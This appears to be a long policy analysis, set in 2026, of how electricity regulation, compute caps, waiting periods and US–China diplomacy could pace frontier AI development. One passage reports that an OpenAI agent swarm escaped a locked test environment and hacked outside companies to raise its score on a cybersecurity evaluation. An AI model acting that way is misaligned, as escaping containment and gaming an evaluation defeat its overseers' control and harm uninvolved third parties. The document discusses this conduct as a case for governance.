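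PJM's plan was a response to concerns about blackouts and electricity bills. PJM presented it as consistent with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment by technology companies to cover the cost of the power they need. Unlike the pledge, PJM's tariff would have been binding.

On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan. It accepted the 50 MW definition and a registry of large users, but objected that PJM would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed" (quoted by Gayed), because states regulate retail service. FERC also thought the plan might discriminate unfairly between customers, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Neither objection concerned rivalry with China. The ruling does not protect data centres from having their power cut first, since a state can still order this and PJM can file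 an improved plan.

Texas had already passed a law that did what PJM could not do through its tariff. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, covers new users of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator orders emergency cuts, and the operator can tell sites with enough backup generation to switch to it. Applicants must also disclose whether they have requested power for the same project elsewhere in the state. Texas could pass such a law easily because it regulates both its grid and its retail customers. The states in PJM would each have to act separately, and a developer could avoid the requirements by building in a state that had none.

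Developers often apply for power in several places and build in one, which makes demand hard to forecast. PJM planned a one-off purchase of power from new plants to fill its shortfall, initially 6,800 MW. FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months while it examined who should pay, and Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* that PJM had to delay the auction. By November the target had fallen to as little as 630 MW because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large users, according to analysts cited by Howland (2026) in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A drop of about 90% within weeks suggests that nobody knows how much power AI will need. In a rare filing, the Energy Department asked PJM to track which projects open so that it could charge the right customers for new generation (Howland, 2026, *DOE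 presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

Other new rules concern the stability of the grid. In July 2024, a fault caused data centres in northern Virginia to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards, now wants owners and operators of large computing sites to register with it. It and PJM submitted separate reliability proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Such rules could raise costs slightly, but they are not intended to limit computing and probably won't.

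### A moratorium and the "gift to Beijing"

The AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214 in the Senate, H.R. 9442 in the House) would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in 2026. It would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The sponsors also want to bar exports of AI computing hardware, including chips, to countries without comparable safeguards. Sanders has separately proposed banning superintelligent AI.

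The bill's stated trigger is AI safety, but much of its support comes from anger about electricity prices. Several House Democrats promoted the bill on 17 November at a Capitol event hosted by the advocacy group Food & Water Watch, where Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about rising costs, a strained grid and dirty air and water. These concerns broaden the coalition but make it less reliable for anyone mainly worried about losing control of AI, because a data centre that paid for its own clean power would satisfy many of the bill's supporters without making its models any safer.

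Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium in November. His bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the GRID Act (Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers), aims to keep data centres from raising electricity bills. It would require new data centres to get their electricity from sources off the public grid and give existing ones ten years to switch. This would slow construction where developers could not get turbines or fuel, but it would not limit other developers.

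Neither bill is law, and both will lapse in January, along with the pending chip bills, unless Congress passes them first. The moratorium's prospects will improve somewhat once the Democrats take control, because Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, is their senior member on the House Rules Committee, which decides how bills reach the floor. But it would normally need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump, whose administration promotes data centres, could veto it, which would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override. A national moratorium before 2029 therefore looks unlikely without a serious AI accident. State and local limits are more plausible because they don't need approval from the Senate or the president.

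Opponents argue that a moratorium would help China, which would keep building while American construction stopped. The export clause partly addresses this, because China has no law of the kind the sponsors want, so the chips that American data centres could not use would not go there instead. The clause might be stricter than current policy, under which officials can license H200s case by case. But it would not limit China's own chip production, and American allies without comparable laws would also lose access to American chips. Chipmakers that could not supply new data centres at home or sell to most countries abroad would have few buyers left. The sponsors may see the export limits as pressure on other governments to regulate, but those governments could buy Chinese chips instead.

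The size of the gift depends on how long the moratorium lasts. Suppose the American total stopped growing entirely in 2027, at 7 to 12 times China's as in Rhodium Group's scenarios, and China's doubled every year:

years to parity = log₂(7) to log₂(12) ≈ 2.8 to 3.6

A six-month moratorium would leave the United States well ahead in compute, but a four-year one might not. The lead could last longer than this suggests, because doubling compute every year would be fast for China, given its shortage of memory, and American compute could still grow if the law let builders put newer chips into old buildings. The objection is weak against a short pause but strong against the bill as written, which has no end date and depends on Congress agreeing about AI.

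### How China directs power to computing

China's central government uses electricity policy mainly to steer where data centres are built. In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and three other bodies finished approving eight national computing hubs under the "East Data, West Computing" programme. Four hubs are near the cities that use the most computing: Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou–Shenzhen and Chengdu–Chongqing. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where land and power are cheap. A follow-up plan in December 2023 called for the hubs to host more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025.

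The government attaches efficiency rules to this. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = electricity used by the whole site ÷ electricity used by its computing equipment

An NDRC action plan of July 2024 set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for new projects in the hubs and a national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. It also set a target for new data centres in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. These rules restrict wasteful buildings without limiting AI. A 100 MW site has 67 MW left for computing at a PUE of 1.5 and 83 MW at 1.2, so meeting the stricter standard allows about a quarter more computing with the same grid connection.

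Of all the power policies on either side, the subsidies that some Chinese local governments offer data centres are the most clearly designed for the rivalry with the United States. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used foreign chips such as Nvidia's. The discount makes up for part of the Chinese chips' inefficiency. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia needs about 2.6 times as much power per unit of compute as Abilene. Even at half price, its electricity would cost about 1.3 times as much per unit of compute as it would for a site as efficient as Abilene paying the full local price.

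China can restrict the electricity that data centres receive. A construction project that will use more than 5 million kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 0.57 MW, normally needs an energy review before building starts, and officials can reject the project. In 2021, the city of Beijing adopted surcharges of 0.2 to 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour for data centres with poor power usage effectiveness (PUE), a measure of energy efficiency. During a drought in August 2022, Sichuan shut factories for more than a week to keep homes supplied. Provincial officials could immediately take a step that FERC told PJM it had no authority to take. These measures serve energy, climate and reliability goals, and none of them sets a quota for AI training or is aimed at dangers from AI itself.

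### Is electricity a good way to limit AI?

Large power connections are hard to hide and slow to build, which makes them useful for monitoring an agreement. A government that refused new connections would strongly affect how much compute the country had in three years, but would have little effect on next year's models, which developers would train in data centres that already have power. Cutting power to existing sites would work immediately, but would also disrupt the hospitals, banks and other businesses that use them.

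Electricity rules can make only coarse distinctions between power users, as grid operators' definitions show. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, proposes to call a site a "computational load" if it draws more than 50 MW in total and at least 25 MW of that is for information technology equipment, according to *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026). This definition would distinguish a data centre from a steel mill, but not a laboratory training a dangerous model from a company streaming films.

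A power limit also cannot control which work a developer cuts. Suppose a regulator cut power by 20% at a company that divides its compute evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025. If compute fell in proportion, the company could cut only the compute that serves users and leave research untouched, or cut only research, which would shrink by 40%. A developer that believed it was in a race would probably protect research, so the limit might reduce service to the public before it slowed dangerous work.

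The thresholds also exclude data centres with substantial computing power. Allowing for cooling and other overheads, a data centre just below 50 MW can run about 20,000 Blackwell chips, more than 60 times the number that triggers the November export rule on remote access. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 10²⁶ 8-bit operations a month. PJM counts buildings within a mile of one another as one site, but a developer could spread experiments over several sites more than a mile apart.

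Companies can also leave the grid and use on-site power, and the GRID Act would require them to. This would protect households, but the grid operator could no longer cut off AI data centres in an emergency. The bill would therefore weaken one of the few physical controls over AI, even though it looks like a limit on AI. Companies could not all switch to on-site power immediately, because turbine makers have long order backlogs and states could still refuse air-pollution permits or gas pipelines. The richest developers, who also build the most capable models, can get on-site power first.

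A limit in megawatts would affect the two countries differently. Matching restrictions on new power would slow construction sooner in the United States, where electricity is already scarce, so Washington would have reason to object to them. But if both countries reached the same ceiling, the Abilene and Inner Mongolia figures imply that the United States would have about 2.6 times as much compute, which would give Beijing reason to object to an equal ceiling.

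## Could the United States limit its own AI development while China does not?

A limit on electricity cannot target AI research without also affecting other computing. A compute cap could, but no country has adopted one. Proposals to slow AI development through compute caps, waiting periods or bans multiplied in the United States during 2026. Most would start with American companies alone, so their supporters have to explain why China would not continue and take the lead.

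### Three ways to cap compute

A per-run cap sets a maximum number of operations for training one model. A developer can predict the number before it starts, using a common approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A cap on the number of operations in each training run is fairly easy to define, but it leaves out the experiments and synthetic data that make up most research spending. Training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 30 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it learns from) takes about 1.8×10²⁶ operations. The chips at Abilene can perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in about three days, so a cap at that level would let the site train about ten models a month. Developers could also use the uncapped experiments to find methods that produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

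A chip cap limits the total stock of chips, measured in a common unit such as H100-equivalents, that a developer or a country may have. It restricts experiments as well as final training runs, and purchase records and electricity use make large stocks hard to hide. But it doesn't limit how the chips are used. A developer that split a million chips evenly between research and serving customers could double the number used for research, without acquiring more, if it stopped serving customers. Few companies could afford to lose that revenue for long, though one that believed it was close to full recursive self-improvement might try.

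A share cap limits the fraction of compute that a developer spends on improving its models. It covers experiments and leaves ordinary service alone, but someone has to decide what each computing job is for. It also lets research grow with the total:

research compute = permitted share × total compute

A developer that cut research from 64% of its compute to 15% would keep 23% of its research compute. If its total compute then doubled every year, its research compute would return to its old level in about two years. A cap on the share of compute used for research would therefore limit research for long only if chips were capped too.

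Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, but they don't limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duties include assessing risks, publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls this use of compute a regulatory trigger. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) explains that compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability and risk, and because outsiders can verify it. The same methods of measuring compute could also support a cap on the amount used in training.

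### How pacing became a mainstream proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. According to Fortune (2026), its condition was that several well-funded leading laboratories in more than one country would all stop on the same terms.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the swarm incident that Amodei later cited. Its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page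 analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

By the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a cap, and they did not all want the same thing. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, the signatories were asking for a limit on future acceleration.

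The U.S. government had already held back individual models by then. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. These restrictions were binding, but they applied to the use of finished models, and the companies could still build better ones.

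Amodei's first essay followed in September. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI incident showed what a badly aligned swarm might do. He proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax.

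The administration responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord has four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor to check them again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It mentions that laws might eventually be appropriate, but it creates no legal requirements and sets no limit on compute or speed. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

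### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Parekh summarises them in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as release.
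- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

None of these is a compute cap, but the capability thresholds could have a similar effect by stopping a training run. The most specific is the waiting period. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend it substantially. He prefers a wait to a simple ban on recursive self-improvement because a ban would require a clear line between the routine use of AI in research and a model building its own successor.

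The effect of a waiting period depends on how often new models arrive. If a developer finishes one every 120 days, a 14-day wait would let the newest model help with research for 106 of those days, while a 90-day wait would leave only 30. The previous model would keep working in the meantime, so the developer would lose only the new model's extra help. That loss could still be large if each generation is much better at research than the last. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

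Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, and still allows safety and security research during the wait. It also delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Anthropic can reverse any of these steps at any time.

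The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days almost absurdly short. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of models come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would gain 84 days, while six waits of 90 days would gain about 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals assume no progress during the waits, so the real delay would be shorter. Whether the wait is 14 or 90 days still matters far more than whether a developer adopts some waiting period.

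### Moving compute from research to customers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and policy proposals, design a share cap. Its first part is regular public disclosure. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used, how long it took, and whether the output fed into training. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit and classify each job by whether it helped to improve capabilities. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

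The company would next move compute away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an imaginary company (the published shares add up to slightly less than 100%):

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
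| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Their main proposal is stricter than this example, with a 15% cap from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is not enough unless governments use that year to agree on something more durable.

The cap counts any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole, since almost any experiment can have a safety purpose, but it also means some of the best safety research must compete with ordinary capabilities work for the same 15%. For example, a method that helps a weak model supervise a stronger one could easily make the stronger model more useful as well. Larsen and Dean admit that there are many edge cases and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

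An earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), avoids having to classify research by purpose. It would require companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and at least 25% on "transparent" safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would check only that companies published the code and outputs from the transparent share, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little from secretly using the transparent share for capabilities research, because its competitors could read the results. Chinese developers could read them too, which conflicts with the policy's aim of leaving China less to copy.

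The same proposal includes three other options. The government could order a temporary halt to all capability improvements, or let companies automate research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. If a company produced a new model every 120 days, the newest one permitted would be at least two generations behind. In the long term, Lifland and colleagues prefer a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and enforce a limit, such as less than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. That limit is alarmingly lax, because a constant 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% in a year. Assessors also cannot yet estimate such probabilities with much precision.

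The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would make the limit conditional. Regulators would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks, and only companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to shift compute and staff to other uses. This avoids a slowdown that proves unnecessary, but it depends on measuring the danger in time, when AI research may be moving faster than it does now.

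### The superintelligence ban and other measures

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would be easier to defend politically, but its drafters would face the difficulty of defining what to prohibit, which led Amodei to propose a waiting period.

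| Measure | What it limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU and California compute thresholds | Nothing; they trigger duties | Law in force |
| White House accord | Nothing; it calls for controls and audits | Voluntary, six companies |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new model to improve others, for 14 days | Voluntary, one company |
| Amodei's waiting period | The same use, for 60–90 days | Outline for a law |
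| Larsen and Dean's share cap | Capabilities research, to 15% of compute | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligent AI and its precursors | Bill, not passed |

No measure in force limits how quickly an American company may improve its models or how much compute it may use for this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to improve when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, though Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. States may act sooner. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm just because they complied with the federal law.

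### Would China overtake?

American limits would bind companies in the United States, while DeepSeek and Huawei could continue as before. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If every American developer copied Anthropic's six-week delay and China kept its pace, the United States would lose between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The loss could be much greater if AI self-improvement accelerates progress, because a three-month delay near the start could later mean a wide gap in capability. Amodei rejects a halt because of this risk, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

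A delay by one company harms the country much less. If Anthropic waits while OpenAI and Google continue, it may lose customers to them, but the American lead over China stays about the same. The objection applies fully only to a limit that covers all the leading American developers, and that kind of limit would also do the most to slow dangerous research.

Even then, the United States has a lot of compute to spare. Count China's compute as one unit, and suppose that Chinese developers spend 64% of it on capabilities research, like Larsen and Dean's imaginary company. A 15% cap would still leave America with more research compute than China if

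0.15 × American compute > 0.64

which requires an American advantage of about 4.3 to 1. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027 put it at 7 to 1 or 12 to 1. Three of its four outcomes for 2030 also pass the test, but the fourth, 3 to 1, does not. If China devoted all its compute to research, the United States would need an advantage of about 6.7 to 1, so the lower figure for 2027 would only just be enough.

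These ratios somewhat overstate the American advantage. They count all the compute installed in the United States, including chips that frontier developers do not control, and American companies duplicate one another's experiments. Still, a 15% cap in 2027 would probably not leave China with more research compute than the United States. The cap would become riskier towards 2030, especially if Washington relaxed export controls, so it depends on restricting China's supply of chips.

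### Would a slower America slow China?

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing the pace of AI development in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms and model weights to steal. Copying can also help a follower catch up more easily than it can help it take the lead, so Chinese developers would need their own advances to overtake American ones.

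A simple model gives an idea of how much this could help. Suppose both countries now progress at the same speed, a share *c* of China's progress depends on American work, and the United States slows to a fraction *s* of its present speed. Then

China's speed = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *s*

rate at which the lead shrinks = (1 − *c*) × (1 − *s*)

If the United States has a nine-month lead over China and wants to keep at least three months of it, it could develop AI at half speed for 12 months, assuming China copies nothing. If half of China's progress depends on American work, the United States could do so for 24 months.

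That second figure is too optimistic because it is based on the assumption that Chinese developers run short of things to copy as soon as America slows. A developer nine months behind still has nine months of existing American work to catch up with. By the time it has done so, the lead has shrunk to four and a half months. The American slowdown begins to hold China back only after that point.

| Share of China's progress that depends on American work | Months until the margin is reached, if copying slows at once | If China first works through existing American advances |
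|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| 25% | 16 | 13 |
| 50% | 24 | 15 |
| 75% | 48 | 21 |

The delay in the effect removes three-quarters of the extra time, however much China depends on American work. The remaining time is one month if a quarter of China's progress depends on American work and nine months if three-quarters does, but the true share is unknown. The reply to the "China would overtake" objection is therefore right about the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size in the first year, which matters most for a temporary slowdown.

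The form of the limit also affects how easily Chinese companies can copy American models. Distillation needs access to a model's outputs, so Anthropic's pause in general releases could soon leave Chinese companies with less to learn from. A share cap could give them more for a while, because a company with more compute for customers has good reason to offer its current models widely and cheaply. Delays make theft harder only if companies use the time to protect their weights. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. It could have done that without postponing a model, although it says the delay helped it assign more people to the work. Better security and tighter access would slow copying even if America kept its present pace, so they are not by themselves reasons to slow down.

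### Who should set the pace?

Many critics of Anthropic want a slowdown but do not trust companies to decide its size. Stanton reports that Amodei, too, warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves. His company's choice of 14 days, when he recommends 60 to 90 for everyone, is good evidence for that warning. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company with good safety practices pushes others to adopt them. Mowshowitz doubts this strategy, arguing that such a company also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

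Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever its competitors do. Under this rule, no company can excuse itself by pointing to the others. But if the others carried on, the main benefit would have to come from the shock to public opinion, and the company that stopped would lose its influence over how they built the technology. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, takes a middle position in a comment on the July letter. He would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

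Others reject a slowdown altogether. The Trump administration wants companies to press ahead and police themselves, and Trump has vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Axios points to the money at stake, with about 40% of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI. Delaying useful AI could also delay medical treatments. Amodei acknowledges this, and writes that his father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. The medical argument is a strong one against a long halt, but much weaker against a pace like the one Ball describes, which would still be faster than today's.

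Companies that want to slow down together also risk violating antitrust law. Amodei writes in his September essay that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself. Developers that privately agreed to postpone their next models could face criminal charges and lawsuits for triple damages. A safety motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

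A company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic has done, and companies may lobby together for a law that binds them all. Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants some protection from antitrust claims, although the law is meant to increase production and slowing AI down would be an unusual use of it. The White House accord calls for its signatories to meet regularly about safety standards. Without new legislation, American companies face much less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a model than in agreeing on when to train the next one.

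## Could Washington and Beijing agree on a shared limit?

An agreement with China would answer the main objection to slowing down American AI companies, because Chinese companies would slow down too. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they did not set a limit on compute or electricity at either the September or the November meeting. The hardest part of negotiating a limit would be deciding which country stays ahead under it, and neither government has publicly proposed an answer.

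### What Trump and Xi agreed

In Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed this a few days later, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised something narrower, a protocol on "best practices" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Rivals can agree on that fairly easily, since neither gains if a terrorist group gets a powerful model. The same visit produced a Board of Trade to negotiate tariffs, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concludes that the board's talks appear to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls.

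Expectations for the September summit in Washington were modest. The analyst Paul Triolo thought officials would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. They would need that definition before they could cap anything. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reports that on the day of the White House talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same.

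The summit still produced two results on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", due to meet next in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House published the same two items but called the technology "super intelligence", a term it said both sides had agreed to use, although China's list calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

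If a swarm of agents like OpenAI's escaped and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate American attack, and a quick call through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But the channel does not restrict building or running such a swarm.

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought "minimum guardrails" for AI would be good but had not discussed what the minimum was. The next day Bessent announced that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Neither point appears in the official Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026). According to that report, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate, guard against AI safety risks, and always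 keep AI under human control. Trump mentioned super intelligence in that account only as an area for closer cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, September | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incidents, September | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" |
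| General safety, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Military AI, November | Humans involved in military decisions | No mention |
| Limit on compute or electricity | None | None |

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. President Biden and Xi reached a clearer understanding in November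 2024. They agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts.

Trump doesn't seem to think minimum guardrails require much law. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he also rejected strong regulation of AI, according to BigGo Finance. Three days earlier, his administration had announced the remote-access rule. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

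### The Chinese position

Chinese officials speak more readily than Trump about controlling AI, but they have not offered to cap it. At the White House in September, Xi called for human control of AI and joint action against its misuse, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He also said the right course was "to draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". American export controls are a way of guarding against China, so this was a polite criticism of them. The commerce ministry attacked Amodei's plan more bluntly. Foreign Minister Wang Yi repeated the points about dialogue and misuse after the talks, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports.

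Some leading Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, who has chaired a government expert committee on AI governance, joined Western researchers in proposing red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This is close to the American proposals for limiting recursive self-improvement, and it shows that the idea has serious support in China. But the scientists did not speak for the state, and they did not propose a numerical limit on compute.

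Other Chinese commentators see less need for a deal. Before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries in July. They also expected tighter American controls and thought these would backfire. If Chinese leaders share this confidence, they have less reason to accept a limit. But they may not share it, since even the Global Times has quoted an analyst who expects the gap between the two countries' best models to last.

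Beijing has not made talks about AI conditional on an end to export controls. Xi met Trump three days after the United States tightened those controls, and they agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations. Beijing has broken off security talks over other grievances, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms-control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its willingness to keep talking now suggests that it values the AI dialogue.

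A binding cap would be harder to agree on. Xi wants the relationship to rest on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and he would struggle to present a limit as fair if the United States could enforce it by withholding chips. For decades, China refused to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms-reduction talks because its arsenal was much smaller, and it argued that the two largest nuclear powers should cut first. The United States likewise has the larger stock of compute, and Bessent insists that American laboratories must keep their lead.

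### Who stays ahead under a cap?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An example shows why that outcome is hard to avoid. Suppose the United States has 7 units of compute and China has 1, as in Rhodium Group's transactional scenario for 2027, and they negotiate a ten-year cap.

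A proportional cap could hold each country at its present level. An equal cap could allow each country up to 7 units, so that the United States stopped growing at once and China continued until it caught up. If China doubled its compute every year, this would take about 2.8 years. Staged convergence is a compromise between the two. The American cap stays at 7 while the Chinese cap rises by the same percentage each year and reaches 7 at the end of the tenth year:

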